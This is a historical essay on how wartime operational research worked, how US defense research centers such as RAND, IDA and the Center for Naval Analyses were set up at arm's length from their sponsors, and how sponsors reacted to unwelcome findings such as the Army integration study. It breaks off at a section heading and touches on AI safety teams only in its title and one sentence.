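# How operational research became a profession after 1945, what happened to its independence, and whether AI safety teams face the same change

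## How wartime operational research worked and what made it independent

Operational research, which Americans call operations research, uses scientific methods to study operations and help the people who make decisions about them. It took shape in Britain shortly before and during the Second World War, when physicists, biologists, mathematicians and engineers went to work inside military headquarters. They gathered records of what aircraft, ships and guns were achieving, tried to explain the results, and advised commanders on what to change, but they gave no orders. After 1945 the work became a civilian profession with its own societies, university courses and industrial departments.

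Many founders and critics of operational research later said that the profession had come to serve whoever paid for it. They said wartime scientists had told commanders things the commanders did not want to hear, while postwar analysts mostly helped clients do what the clients already intended. The same concern now arises at AI companies, which employ staff to study the harm their own models could do. Judging whether independence was lost after 1945 requires first establishing how much independence the wartime groups had.

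The Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), traces the name "operational research" to the air exercises of 1938 and tentatively credits it to A. P. Rowe, who ran the radar research station at Bawdsey on the Suffolk coast. Radar could already detect aircraft, but the plots were imperfect, and Rowe's scientists watched the plotting rooms to learn how to turn them into something a fighter controller could use. By the outbreak of war, a group of these scientists was working at Fighter Command's headquarters. Coastal Command, which hunted submarines from the air, and Bomber Command had their own sections by September 1941. In March 1945, about 200 scientific officers were doing this work for the RAF at home and overseas.

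Little wartime operational research needed advanced mathematics. *The Origins of OR*, a guide from the American professional society INFORMS, describes much of the work as gathering data and doing basic statistics. The physicist Patrick Blackett, who led groups at Anti-Aircraft Command, Coastal Command and then the Admiralty, set out the procedure in a 1941 note. The analyst takes the records of an operation, such as six months of air attacks on submarines, and tries to explain the results using the known performance of the weapons and other relevant facts. The analyst suggests different tactics only after doing this. Blackett thought the first step was valuable by itself because operational staffs often did not know what they were achieving.

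He also warned against reading too much into small numbers. Suppose weapon A has had two successes and weapon B four. If they were equally good and used equally often, chance alone would split six successes at least that unevenly about two times in three. The note grew out of a talk to senior Admiralty staff on 16 September 1941, and according to the catalogue entry for the Royal Society's *Scientists at the Operational Level*, it led to Blackett's Admiralty post that December.

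### The convoy study

The best-known example concerns the size of convoys, the groups of merchant ships that crossed the Atlantic escorted by warships. In the autumn of 1942, German submarines (U-boats) were sinking ships at a crippling rate. The Admiralty believed that large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. It considered 40 ships to be about the best size and banned convoys of more than 60.

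It also had a rule of thumb that a convoy needed three escorts, plus one for every ten merchant ships. Blackett noticed that the rule and the belief were inconsistent. Under the rule, three convoys of 20 ships would get five escorts each, 15 in all, but a single convoy of 60 would get only nine. If nine escorts protect 60 ships as well as five protect 20, combining the three convoys and keeping all 15 escorts should make every ship safer.

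The loss records supported the same conclusion. Blackett's figures, which the military history site Weapons and Warfare reproduces, cover two years of convoys, split into two groups at 40 ships. The smaller convoys averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5 per cent of them, while the larger averaged 54 and lost 1.1 per cent. That is roughly 0.8 of a ship per small convoy and 0.6 per large one, so the larger convoys lost no more ships even in absolute terms.

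A correlation of this kind was not going to overturn naval policy, and the group spent several weeks looking for the mechanism, partly in the accounts of captured U-boat crews. They broke a merchant ship's danger into three steps. A U-boat had to sight the convoy, and the chance of that was nearly the same for large and small convoys. It then had to get through the screen of escorts, and this depended on how many escorts there were per mile of perimeter. Once inside, it sank about the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size, because there were always more targets than it could attack. In symbols, if *p* is the chance of a sighting, *q* the chance of penetrating the screen, *k* the number of ships lost after a penetration and *N* the number of ships in the convoy, then for a single attacker

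fraction of ships lost = *p* × *q* × *k* / *N*.

With *p*, *q* and *k* roughly constant, doubling the size of a convoy halves the risk to each ship. The geometry of a larger convoy reduces the risk further. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) gives the example of merging four convoys into one. The merged convoy has four times the ships and covers four times the area, but its perimeter only doubles, so the combined escorts can guard it twice as densely. This geometric explanation seems to have come after the discovery. A Naval Submarine League review of Stephen Budiansky's book on Blackett credits the explanation to another analyst. It says Blackett worked from the statistics and tested his conclusion by asking how he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic.

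American data support the result. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a report by US Navy analysts, covers 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Convoys of 10 to 29 ships lost an average of 0.9 ships and convoys of 50 to 69 lost 1.0, with almost the same number of escorts. The analysts admitted that such studies covered too few losses for the statistics to be beyond question. They also noted drawbacks of large convoys, which make signalling harder and crowd the ports. If the average ship spends 10 days at sea, lengthening its stay in port from 15 to 20 days cuts the cargo it moves by about a sixth.

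The case for large convoys also depended on how the enemy fought. U-boat commanders prided themselves on slipping through the screen and picking off single ships. Two Admiralty studies considered what would happen if a pack instead fired long-range torpedoes into the convoy from a distance. That tactic would have worked far better against a big, dense convoy, and a computer simulation by Lloyd and colleagues supports the studies. The Germans never adopted it, but the Admiralty's scientists had looked for the conditions under which large convoys would fail, even after winning the argument for them.

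They won it after what Weapons and Warfare quotes as "some weeks of earnest argument". New orders went out in the spring of 1943, and convoys of up to a hundred ships were soon crossing. The convoy study's result may be called an adverse finding, meaning one that contradicts a policy, program or product favored by the sponsor. The sponsor is the body that pays for the analysis and usually receives it first.

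### Five parts of independence

Praise for the independence of the wartime scientists tends to treat several different things as one. An analyst may be free to choose the questions, have access to the evidence, report to someone whose performance is not at issue, be able to disagree without suffering for it, or be able to leave and earn a living elsewhere. A person may have any of these without the others, and the wartime groups had them to very different degrees.

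The sections had some freedom to choose their questions. Harold Larnder, who had led the first section at Fighter Command, wrote a set of rules for Coastal Command's section in June 1943, which the Air Ministry reprints. Larnder wrote that the scope of the work was primarily for commanders to decide, but that a section might also report on a subject simply because it felt it should. The convoy study began somewhat like this. Blackett was assigned to measure how well ships and aircraft protected convoys, and the question of convoy size came up during that work. Routine work could reduce this freedom even when nobody restricted it. Fighter Command's section took on so much statistical work that its staff grew and, according to the official history, it lost its best research characteristics.

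Scientists worked in headquarters mainly because the evidence was there, and their access to it was excellent. The signals, track charts and combat reports were in the operations rooms, and secrecy generally kept them from the government laboratories that designed equipment. Blackett concluded that the analysis could only be done in or near those rooms. At Bomber Command the section could see everything about past operations. Intelligence officers interviewed returning crews using a form whose questions changed with the analysts' needs. The section went through navigators' logs from 1941 and found that on 61 per cent of 178 sorties the navigator never managed to fix the aircraft's position. When Fighter Command's section moved briefly to Garston, near Watford, in 1943, its separation from the operations and intelligence staff soon brought its work below standard.

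The wartime groups' reporting line gave them little independence. The head of a section answered to the commander whose operations the section was studying, and Larnder called service to the command an "absolute and paramount duty". A section could not send a report outside the command without permission, and reports normally went out under a covering letter from the air staff. Larnder also considered what to do when a study showed both the best way to use some piece of equipment and that the command had been using it poorly. He advised telling other commands the best way to use it, in a version that made it impossible to deduce that the command had been using it poorly.

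The Ministry of Aircraft Production, which developed the RAF's equipment and had supplied the sections' staff, wanted the power to hire and direct every scientist who advised the Air Ministry. The air staff refused. The change would have freed the analysts from the commanders, but they would then have judged equipment for the ministry that made it.

One of the most damaging findings about British bombing came from outside the commands. In 1941 the Prime Minister's Statistical Section, which worked under Churchill's scientific adviser Lord Cherwell, examined photographs from night raids in June and July. By the Air Ministry's account, it concluded that only about a quarter of the crews that claimed to have attacked their targets had done so. The study went to Churchill from his own staff, so it did not need a commander's covering letter. Bomber Command's own operational research section did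 not formally exist until that September, so nobody can say what it would have reported.

Analysts could safely disagree with commanders in private. Larnder compared the analyst to a court jester, who could say things that would be treason from anyone else, and told colleagues to use the privilege occasionally and never abuse it. Being civilians helped them speak freely. The head of a section ranked with a wing commander, below the chiefs of the staff branches he advised, but he had direct access to the commander-in-chief and was outside the military promotion system. The head of Fighter Command's section, however, did not think civilian status mattered. He believed that senior officers would listen to any expert who knew the job, and that putting the scientists into the service would at least settle their pay and allowances.

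The analysts' ability to leave is the part of their independence that is easiest to overlook, because nobody needed to use it during the war. Most had come from universities and civilian laboratories and expected to go back when the war ended. Blackett, for example, was a professor of physics both before and after the war. By the account of one recruit, quoted by HistoryNet, the Coastal Command team had eight members from physiology and biology, one of whom specialized in how oysters reproduce, but only three from physics. The rest were four mathematicians and a pair of astronomers. An air marshal could make the war unpleasant for these scientists but had very little say over their careers afterwards. The RAF also drew many of its analysts from government research establishments, and they too had scientific posts to return to.

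In 1947 Owen Wansbrough-Jones, the British Army's scientific adviser, suggested as a principle that operational research should be a period of service in a scientist's life and not a career. RAF planners had similarly hoped that scientists would move between the universities and the services, and that there would be a reserve to call up in another war. This mostly did not happen, because secrecy and the lack of original research put good scientists off and the growing complexity of the equipment made exchange impractical. According to the Air Ministry history, the chief practitioners for some years were people who had learned the work during the war. Rotation also had drawbacks. Some heads of section feared that scientists would go stale if they stayed in one place, but several who did stay got better at the job. Staff officers in the home commands rarely stayed longer than a year, so the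 scientists were often the only people who remembered what had already been tried.

### How far the wartime groups challenged anyone

The scientists and the commanders they advised shared a purpose. Blackett and the admirals both wanted fewer ships sunk, so the finding that large convoys were safer contradicted a belief without threatening anyone's objective. Bomber Command set up its operational research section to raise efficiency "in terms of bombs on the target per aircraft lost". A scientist using that measure could show that the bombing was inaccurate, but not whether bombing German cities was the right use of the aircraft.

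Commands also made decisions without consulting their research sections. Coastal Command's section had no representative at the meeting where the command decided to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace its 250-pound depth charge. The official history calls the decision almost certainly a mistake, and the depth charge remained the best weapon of its kind to the end of the war. Some officers distrusted operational research altogether. Donald Bennett, who commanded the Pathfinders, the crews that marked targets for the other bombers, thought that scientists started from preconceived ideas and then set out to prove them.

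The historian William Thomas argues in *The heuristics of war* (2007) that military planning already had technically sophisticated working methods, and that the scientists studied those methods with the self-discipline they had learned in the laboratory rather than trying to replace them. He rejects the view that people listened to the scientists because science carried authority, which scientists kept by standing apart from those they advised. In *Negotiating Expertise*, a later essay for CASTAC's anthropology of science blog, Thomas points to a 1953 lecture in which Blackett treated the officers as the experts and described scientists who had "soaked themselves in the atmosphere of an operational command". On Thomas's account, the scientists drew out the reasoning behind a decision, probed its logic and collected data to see what followed, and officers could usually judge for themselves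 whether the result was useful.

In the convoy study, Blackett's group took the Admiralty's own escort rule, showed what it implied, and then spent weeks assembling an explanation that naval officers could check against experience. An earlier episode suggests that analysis may be ignored without that contact with officers. *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* (Waters, 2023) describes a mathematical analysis of convoy defense by a reserve officer named Appleyard, which the Admiralty printed early in 1918. It went unheeded, and Waters, a naval historian, found it in the vaults after the Second World War.

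Thomas's account needs some qualification. In his 1941 note, Blackett wrote that war operations involve probability and the theory of errors, in which scientists are trained and officers generally are not, and he promised that numerical thinking would help to avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion". He was claiming a special competence, even if a modest one. According to HistoryNet, he also picked recruits for their readiness to challenge the rules and dogmas of military organizations. Closeness to the officers got the scientists a hearing, but they also needed to offer ideas the officers had not thought of.

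Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime science agency, at first resisted taking operational research into it. According to Surfing Complexity's *OR, DevOps, and LFI*, which summarizes a chapter by the historian Erik Rau, Bush wanted to protect civilian scientists from military interference and thought that developing equipment and analyzing its performance seldom mixed well. He gave way because demand from the services was too strong. His worry was reasonable, since scientists who depend on officers for their data and their audience may come to see things as the officers do.

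Being outside the services did not guarantee reliable analysis either. Cherwell's office exposed the failure of the night bombing, but according to Waters it also produced misleading convoy statistics. Waters says Cherwell overrode the Naval Staff and had ships lost after leaving their escorts counted as convoy losses, which made sailing in convoy look more dangerous than it was. Waters detested Cherwell, so the charge deserves some caution. If it is even partly right, Cherwell helped over the bombing and did serious harm over the convoys, though he was equally independent of the air marshals and the admirals.

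### The claim and what would test it

The claim about the postwar profession is that analysts came to serve their sponsors more and challenge them less. It usually suggests that they gradually lost one or more parts of their independence without anyone deciding that they should. The claim would gain support if sponsors began choosing the questions or became the only source of data, if analysts' careers came to depend on a single sponsor, and if adverse findings then became rarer or led to people losing jobs and contracts. If analysts became deferential before their contracts and careers changed, those changes did not cause the deference.

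The claim would be weaker if analysts continued to contradict the sponsors who paid them, especially if they kept their positions. It would also be weaker if the wartime record was not as good as the founders remembered. There is some reason to suspect this, because the Air Ministry history relies mainly on accounts that the sections wrote about themselves, and examples such as the convoy study are famous because they succeeded.

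Counting published disagreements will not show whether operational research lost its independence. Under Larnder's rules, a command's failings were discussed only within that command, so a historian reading only the circulated reports would have found little criticism. The same could be true of any later group whose reports belong to its sponsor. The questions also changed. Blackett could test the Admiralty's belief against two years of sinkings, but an analyst comparing weapons that nobody has yet built has no such record, and may contradict the sponsor less often even if equally willing to do so.

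## How American defense research centers were set up at arm's length from their sponsors

In 1945 most of the scientists who had worked for the American armed forces wanted to go back to their universities. The services hoped to keep some of them, but civil service pay was too low and few scientists wanted to work under military administration. The services therefore paid outside organizations to employ the scientists. Such nonprofit or university-run organizations, which work mainly for one government sponsor without being part of it, may be called arm's-length centers. They are still closer to the government than an ordinary contractor that bids for each job.

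Pay was one reason for keeping the analysts outside government, and independence was another. The Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), written for Congress, points out that government employees may find it hard to judge equipment their own boss has ordered. Wartime analysts had been in much this position, whereas an analyst on a university's payroll would at least have a different employer.

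Under such an arrangement, a military service that wants a group of analysts signs a contract with a university, company or nonprofit corporation. The contractor hires the analysts, and the service covers the cost with money voted by Congress. The service and the center agree on what to study, the service gives the analysts access to its files, and the center sends the finished reports to the service. When the contract runs out, the service decides whether to renew it. Whoever controls one of these steps has some power over the analysis, and the services divided that power in different ways.

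### The Navy, the Air Force and the Army

The Navy changed as little as it could. Its Operations Research Group ended the war with about 80 scientists and a budget of $800,000 a year. Admiral Ernest King, the Chief of Naval Operations, wanted to keep the group, so the Navy asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to take it over. MIT was reluctant to sponsor people it had never seen who worked 500 miles from its campus, but it accepted a three-year contract on 1 November 1945.

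The group, renamed the Operations Evaluation Group, kept its office in the Pentagon and its teams at the major commands, but shrank to about 25 scientists and a budget of $300,000 a year. It hoped to spend its first year writing up its wartime work. It issued some 55 studies in 1946, but new assignments from the Navy came in faster than it could handle them. MIT gave the analysts an employer outside the Navy, but there is little sign that the university influenced what they worked on.

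At a conference on 1 October 1945, leaders of the Army Air Forces, which became the Air Force in 1947, concluded that the new kind of research organization they wanted should start inside an existing firm, partly because they doubted that a university would want such secret work. On 2 March 1946 they gave the Douglas Aircraft Company a $10 million contract for Project RAND, short for "research and development". RAND was to study intercontinental warfare other than surface warfare, which left it broad freedom to choose its questions. Its first report, two months later, was a preliminary design for a spaceship to circle the Earth.

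Housing the Air Force's advisers at RAND inside Douglas, an aircraft manufacturer, soon made rival manufacturers suspicious. Douglas was unhappy too, because it thought officials anxious to look fair had denied it contracts it might otherwise have won. RAND therefore became a separate nonprofit corporation in 1948, with its own board and initial funding from the Ford Foundation, and signed its own contract with the Air Force on 4 November. The complaints that led to the separation were about RAND's closeness to a manufacturer, and by the Office of Technology Assessment's account, nobody worried that it was too close to the Air Force.

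The Army sent its scientists home in 1945. General Dwight Eisenhower, its chief of staff, recommended in April 1946 that the Army contract for scientific help, and in 1948 it created what became the Operations Research Office, under a contract with Johns Hopkins University. The Army hoped that a university would attract able people and give them intellectual independence. But the office had little to do with the university. It worked first at Fort McNair in Washington and later in Chevy Chase, Maryland, and its military adviser was a senior Army officer, usually a colonel.

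Many of the office's researchers thought they should explore every aspect of warfare, while the Army mainly wanted help with logistics and supply. The contract with Johns Hopkins gave the office's director, Ellis Johnson, some protection, because the Army could not dismiss him itself. When it wanted him out in 1961 and Johns Hopkins refused to remove him, the Army and the university had to end the entire contract.

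### The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group and the Institute for Defense Analyses

None of these centers was well placed to settle arguments between the services. By 1948 the Air Force and the Navy were quarrelling over nuclear bombing and aircraft carriers, and James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, wanted impartial advice about competing weapons. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group (WSEG) was meant to provide it.

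*Analytical Support for the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, a 1979 history that John Ponturo wrote at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), traces the group's founding through official records. Vannevar Bush's proposal for the group reached the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, in February 1948, and Forrestal approved the founding directive on 11 December 1948. The Office of Technology Assessment's date of fall 1947 is therefore about a year too early. The press heard about the directive on 7 January 1949, which probably explains why some accounts give 1949.

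Much of the delay came from a dispute over who would control the group. Bush wanted to place it under the Research and Development Board, which he chaired. General Omar Bradley, the Army's new chief of staff, objected that the board could then "dictate" strategic considerations to the Chiefs. The Chiefs asked that the group confine itself to technical questions and that its findings not be binding. Forrestal agreed to make the findings advisory but refused to limit the group's scope, because he thought technical questions could not be separated from operational ones. The directive called for "rigorous, unprejudiced, and independent analyses". It also let the Chiefs and the board comment on most reports before they were formally submitted.

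The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group (WSEG) started as an ordinary government office with about 50 professionals, half military officers and half civilians. A three-star officer directed it, and a scientist, typically on leave from a university, served as research director. It could not recruit enough good civilians. By 1955 it had produced 15 reports and was badly behind with its work.

A committee set up by the Chiefs looked into using a contractor that year. It conceded that pay was only part of the problem, and that scientists also wanted the freedom to reach unprejudiced conclusions. But it wanted a contractor to attract scientists without having any say over their conclusions, and it preferred a contract in which the contractor "has no responsibility for the substantive results of the work".

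James Killian, the president of MIT, reluctantly agreed that MIT would hold the contract briefly while he organized a group of universities to take it over. That group incorporated IDA in April 1956, with five member universities, a board of university officials, and a $500,000 grant from the Ford Foundation, enough to cover about three months' expenses.

Under the new arrangement, some people worked for both the contractor and the government. Albert Hill, a physicist at MIT, was employed by the contractor to lead its scientists. He was also WSEG's research director, an unpaid government post in which he supervised the work that WSEG's military director assigned. Killian nominated him, but the Chiefs and two levels of the Defense Department had to approve. The contractor's scientists and WSEG's officers worked in neighboring offices in the Pentagon, and according to IDA's history, most outsiders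 did not know of any formal distinction between them.

IDA later took on other clients and put the scientists who served WSEG into a separate division. A WSEG board reviewed the division's finished work and arranged its distribution. The head of the division was also WSEG's research director and so acted for both the contractor and the client, which made it unclear whether IDA or the government was responsible for a study's conclusions.

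After an investigation by Congressman Chester Holifield, the Defense Department and IDA changed the arrangement late in 1962. They abolished the double posts and took WSEG's review board out of IDA's daily work. Many officers strongly opposed the reform because they thought it would end military control over WSEG's studies and weaken professional officers' influence on defense decisions. Because of their objections, WSEG regained part of its control. In 1964 WSEG and its IDA division moved from the Pentagon into a new building with the rest of IDA, so the two staffs still worked in the same place after the reform.

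It is hard to tell whether the reform made the studies franker. Ponturo reports that WSEG had a reputation for exceptional objectivity, though some critics thought its studies "watered down". He did not try to judge the studies' quality or their effect on decisions. IDA was also writing about its own past for the Joint Chiefs, who had been its client.

### The Bell Report

The 1962 reform came during a wider argument over contractors. Private firms objected to competing with organizations that the government had created and paid for. In June 1961 the House Appropriations Committee described many of the contracts with nonprofits as "merely a subterfuge to avoid the restrictions of civil service salary scales". This was partly true, since one of the original purposes had been to escape those salary scales.

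President Kennedy appointed a committee under David Bell, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, to review government contracting for research. Its report, usually called the Bell Report, came out on 30 April 1962. It dealt with the research centers only in passing, but it endorsed the main argument for having them. The committee thought that nonprofit organizations could have "a degree of independence, both from Government and from the commercial market", and could therefore be a useful source of objective advice if they were "strongly led". A center's independence would thus depend on its leaders as well as its contract.

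Besides supporting the use of outside advisers, the committee recommended raising federal salaries so that the government could attract and keep first-class scientists of its own. An agency with no scientists of its own will struggle to judge the advice it buys, and may find it easier to judge a center by how agreeable it is.

### Devices meant to protect independence

The Air Force located RAND in California so that officials in Washington would not interrupt it with daily requests. When RAND became a separate corporation, the Air Force promised to give it as much freedom as possible to plan its own research and little day-to-day staff work, according to IDA's history.

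RAND used this freedom to keep control of its program, but work that required frequent contact with officials went to other organizations. In 1948 the Air Force decided that the air defense research RAND was willing and able to do would not meet its needs, and the services asked MIT to establish a laboratory instead. RAND also declined to take over an office that analyzed proposed weapons for Air Force planners, because it regarded this as staff work. In 1958 it helped set up another nonprofit, Analytic Services, to do the job from Virginia, close to the office that needed it.

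Distance had hurt the work of Fighter Command's section during the war, but RAND could work at a distance because it mostly studied wars that had not happened, so there were no combat reports to collect.

Nonprofit status and bans on making products dealt with the problem that RAND had met at Douglas. The Air Force ran into it again with missiles. In 1954 it hired the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation to oversee the engineering of its intercontinental missile and gave the division doing the work access to other companies' proprietary information. The contract barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making hardware, but the ban did not cover its financial backer, the manufacturer Thompson Products, and the two companies merged in 1958. A House subcommittee recommended turning the division into a nonprofit, but the merged company would not give it up, so in 1960 the Air Force created a new nonprofit, the Aerospace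 Corporation, to do the work.

These rules removed a center's reason to favor its own products or its parent company's, but not its reason to please its sponsor. They may have strengthened that second reason by leaving the center with few other customers.

The University of Rochester tried to protect directly the Center for Naval Analyses' freedom to choose its research questions. In 1962 the Navy had merged the Operations Evaluation Group and several smaller groups into the center, under a contract with the Franklin Institute, a scientific nonprofit. The Navy became dissatisfied and looked for a new contractor, and Rochester agreed to take over on 1 August 1967 on two conditions. The center would spend 23 percent of its budget on research it initiated itself, and another 5 percent would pay for the university's own research on subjects of possible use to the Navy. The contract also provided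 for wider distribution of the center's studies.

Under the 23 percent rule, an analyst could study an awkward question without first finding an officer willing to ask it. Rochester could insist on the rule because the Navy needed a new contractor and wanted a university. But the Navy still supplied all this money and could look for another contractor, as it did in 1983.

A panel of Pentagon advisers later recommended something similar for all the defense centers. The Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Federal Contract Research Center Utilization* (1976) proposed that a negotiated share of each center's work go to research the center had initiated. The fees that centers received on top of their costs already paid for a little independent research, but the task force thought this was not enough.

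The Defense Science Board task force also thought that centers doing studies, rather than engineering or laboratory work, particularly needed line-item funding. A line item is a separate entry in the budget that Congress votes on. It can keep the office whose program is under study from deciding whether to pay for the analysts. The task force warned that putting control of a center too low in the hierarchy could defeat the purpose of having a critical outside view. However, the task force was not a detached observer, since its five members were the president of a research laboratory, executives from Lockheed and Bell Laboratories, a retired general and a retired admiral.

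Line items never became the centers' main source of money. In 1995 they provided less than a tenth of what the Defense Department spent at its centers. RAND's original project, by then called Project Air Force, had a line item, but the Air Force still recommended the amount, and a board made up mostly of generals set the broad direction of its research. The Air Force had promised much more freedom in 1948.

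### The rules for federally funded centers

For almost forty years, no government-wide rules covered these centers. Agencies usually settled case by case who owned a center's property and who could release its results. RAND placed its unclassified reports in 40 American libraries from 1953, while WSEG handled distribution of the studies IDA did for it.

In 1967 a federal science council introduced the name "federally funded research and development center", or FFRDC, and a definition that mostly described what already existed. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy revised it on 4 April 1984. In general, an organization now had to meet all of these criteria:

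- It carries out, analyzes, supports or manages research and development, and is not mainly engaged in routine testing, services or production.
- It works at the government's direct request or under a broad charter. The government monitors the results, but does not treat the staff as its own or disrupt their work.
- It gets 70 percent or more of its financial support from the government, usually with one agency predominating.
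- The government owns or pays for most or all of its facilities.
- A university, another nonprofit or an industrial firm runs it as an autonomous organization or a separate unit.
- It has, or expects to have, a long-term agreement with its main sponsor.

Under the policy, the government would create a center to meet a need that its own staff and existing contractors could not meet as well. The center would have unusual access to data held by the government and its suppliers, and reasonably steady support from its sponsor. In return, it would accept only the outside work that the sponsor allowed, avoid organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs to the sponsor.

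The 70 percent criterion made financial dependence on the government part of the definition of a center. A center could serve several government clients, but only with its sponsor's permission. The 1984 policy treated a center's ties to its sponsor as normal, whereas earlier reformers had seen an adviser's ties to a manufacturer as a threat to its objectivity.

The government added another duty when it revised its procurement rules in 1990. A center's relationship with its sponsor was now supposed to help the center maintain its "objectivity and independence" and also to "provide a quick response capability". The Office of Technology Assessment thought this may have been the first official rule to include a duty to respond quickly. Officials could expect results in weeks or months, though the rule did not require centers to answer daily requests. Many officials saw this speed as a center's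 great advantage because ordinary contracting had become so slow.

Responding quickly to a sponsor's urgent requests can be useful to the sponsor and still reduce analysts' independence. It leaves them less time for questions of their own, even if nobody forbids that work. By 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment found that exploratory research had "lost center stage", although it continued.

Since 1 February 2026, the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* has required its contracting officers to use a rewritten version of the government's rules on research contracts. GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, describes the policies on FFRDCs as "retained with plain language improvements". The rewritten text, *FAR Overhaul*, still requires centers to operate with objectivity and independence, and still includes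 quick response among the aims of their relationship with sponsors, but it does not include the 70 percent test.

A sponsoring agreement can last up to five years, and the sponsor must review the center before renewing the agreement. The review covers the center's objectivity and independence, how quickly it can respond, and how well it knows the sponsor's needs. The government must also have enough expertise of its own to evaluate the center's work. A sponsor that withdraws must give other agencies that use the center a chance to take over the sponsorship.

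These are real safeguards, but the head of the sponsoring agency makes the final decision, and the FFRDC rules give a center no right to appeal or to publish. The Department of Defense also forbids funding a center if any of its trustees sits on the board of a profit-making defense contractor, unless the center has an approved conflict-of-interest policy.

The department's order lasts until the department withdraws it or the permanent regulations incorporate it. The government has begun proposing permanent versions of its rewritten procurement rules, according to the law firm Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*.

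### Why long-term funding protects and binds

A center with a five-year agreement does not have to please the official who received its last study to get the next one. It can keep specialists together through a bad year, and it may outlast an officer who dislikes its findings. Steady funding also gives it time to argue against a sponsor's policy. The Office of Technology Assessment describes the successful centers as committed to their sponsors' "objectives (not always the policies)". Blackett had similarly shared the Admiralty's objectives when he contradicted its convoy policy.

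However, the conditions attached to its funding make it difficult for a center to operate without its sponsor. It may not compete for ordinary federal contracts, and it needs permission to take other clients. Working for other clients can also damage its relationship with the sponsor. The Air Force thought of itself as RAND's client in the way a person is a lawyer's client, and it came to feel that RAND's work for the Secretary of Defense's office had compromised that relationship.

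A center's independence also depends on who gets its assets if it closes. If RAND closed, the Ford Foundation would decide which scientific, educational or charitable purposes its assets went to. When the Air Force created the Aerospace Corporation, it insisted that the corporation's assets go to the federal government on closure, and the 1984 policy required the same of all new centers. A new center that broke with its sponsor could therefore lose its buildings and reserves.

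A long-term relationship did not guarantee a steady income either. Congress put a ceiling on total spending at the centers in 1964 and began enforcing it in 1967. Between 1967 and 1975, according to the Defense Science Board, the number of professionals doing defense work at the study centers fell from about 975 to about 660. More than 60 defense centers had lost their special status by 1995. Most survived in some other form, but without the protected relationship with a sponsor that had made them centers.

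Analysts could leave a sponsor more easily than a center could. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, left in 1961 to found the Hudson Institute, and said he was concerned that RAND was becoming a captive of its client. The Hudson Institute was also a federal research center for part of the 1960s, and in 1983 the Navy chose it to run the Center for Naval Analyses.

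## What sponsors did when findings displeased them

A sponsor that disliked a study could ignore it, keep it secret, cut the center's budget or let the contract lapse. Sponsors also did these things for other reasons, such as complaints that a center was slow, expensive, hard to manage or too fond of publicity. Centers that produced unwelcome findings had often drawn one of these complaints too, so a budget cut after such a finding is only weak evidence that the sponsor was punishing the center for it. The evidence is stronger if the sponsor objected to the conclusion itself and had no other serious quarrel with the analysts.

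### The study of racial integration in the Army

In early 1950 the US Army still kept most of its Black soldiers in separate units. A board of senior officers under Lieutenant General Stephen Chamberlin consulted more than 60 leading Army officials and recommended in February that segregation continue. The Korean War, which began that June, made the policy hard to carry out. According to *The Army Integrates*, a chapter of an official Army history, Black enlistment rose so fast that some Black units were 60 percent over their authorized strength, while white units in Korea were losing men in battle. Commanders there began sending Black replacements to white units. Chamberlin's board met again, acknowledged that the integrated units were succeeding, and in April 1951 again recommended segregation. By May, about 61 percent of the Eighth Army's infantry companies were at least partly integrated.

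On 29 March 1951 Major General Ward Maris, the Army staff's head of logistics, asked the Operations Research Office how the Army could best use its Black soldiers. The study, code-named Project CLEAR, combined existing records with a survey of troops in Korea. An opinion research firm did part of the work and wrote the two field reports that Leo Bogart published in *Social research and the desegregation of the U.S. Army* (1969).

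The analysts found that large Black units were on average less reliable than large white ones, as opponents of integration had long pointed out. But small Black units varied widely, and Black soldiers serving individually in integrated units performed about as well as white soldiers. This suggested that the cause was segregation rather than the men. White officers commanding Black units tended to blame their difficulties on race, while those commanding integrated units saw theirs as ordinary military problems. Integration had raised the morale of Black soldiers without lowering that of white soldiers, whose attitudes generally improved as they experienced it. The analysts concluded that segregation made the Army less effective.

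This finding contradicted official policy, the Chamberlin board and much of the Army staff. That May, General Wade Haislip, the vice chief of staff, told the Secretary of the Army to do nothing that would lead to the immediate end of segregated units. But Haislip's superior, General J. Lawton Collins, already thought the Army would have to integrate, as did General Matthew Ridgway, the commander in the Far East. On 14 May, Ridgway asked for permission to abolish segregation in his command.

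The Army approved Ridgway's plan on 1 July. Collins heard and accepted the Project CLEAR conclusions on 23 July, and the Army announced the integration of the Far East Command three days later. *The Army Integrates* is clear that the decision came first, although the sequence made it look as though the study had led to it. The study later helped persuade traditionalists that the Army should integrate worldwide. It also protected Collins and the Secretary against the charge that they had made a political decision instead of a military one.

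An Army personnel team that went to Korea in April 1951 had reached much the same conclusion by asking combat commanders. So the Army could learn that integration worked without an arm's-length center, though it may have needed one to convince people who distrusted the commanders' judgment or the politicians' motives.

The Project CLEAR analysts also did not question the Army's assumption that the proportion of Black soldiers in a unit should be limited. They suggested that 15 to 20 percent was an effective upper limit for the time being, and the Army continued to limit the proportion in combat units. *The Army Integrates* points out that nobody seems to have asked why a limit based on race would make a unit work better. The study contradicted the policy of segregation but also gave scientific support to a quota.

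The Operations Research Office suffered no visible penalty. Its staff had grown from fewer than 40 to about 300 by the Korean truce in 1953, and it kept its contract for another eight years. The Army did restrict the report, and for more than a decade even an edited version remained for official use only. The restrictions kept outsiders from checking the evidence, but the main conclusions were public by 1954. That year *Utilization of Negro Manpower in the Army*, an article in the American operations research society's journal, stated that integrated units made better use of manpower and that resistance fell with experience. Bogart, who had worked on the study, published a magazine article that December citing a draft of it. The New York Public Library's *Utilization of Negro Manpower in the Army collection* includes his later correspondence with officials about declassifying the full report.

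Other analysts could reasonably infer that contradicting official policy was safe when the chief of staff agreed with them, but they had little basis for predicting what would happen when he did not.

### Why the Army ended the Operations Research Office

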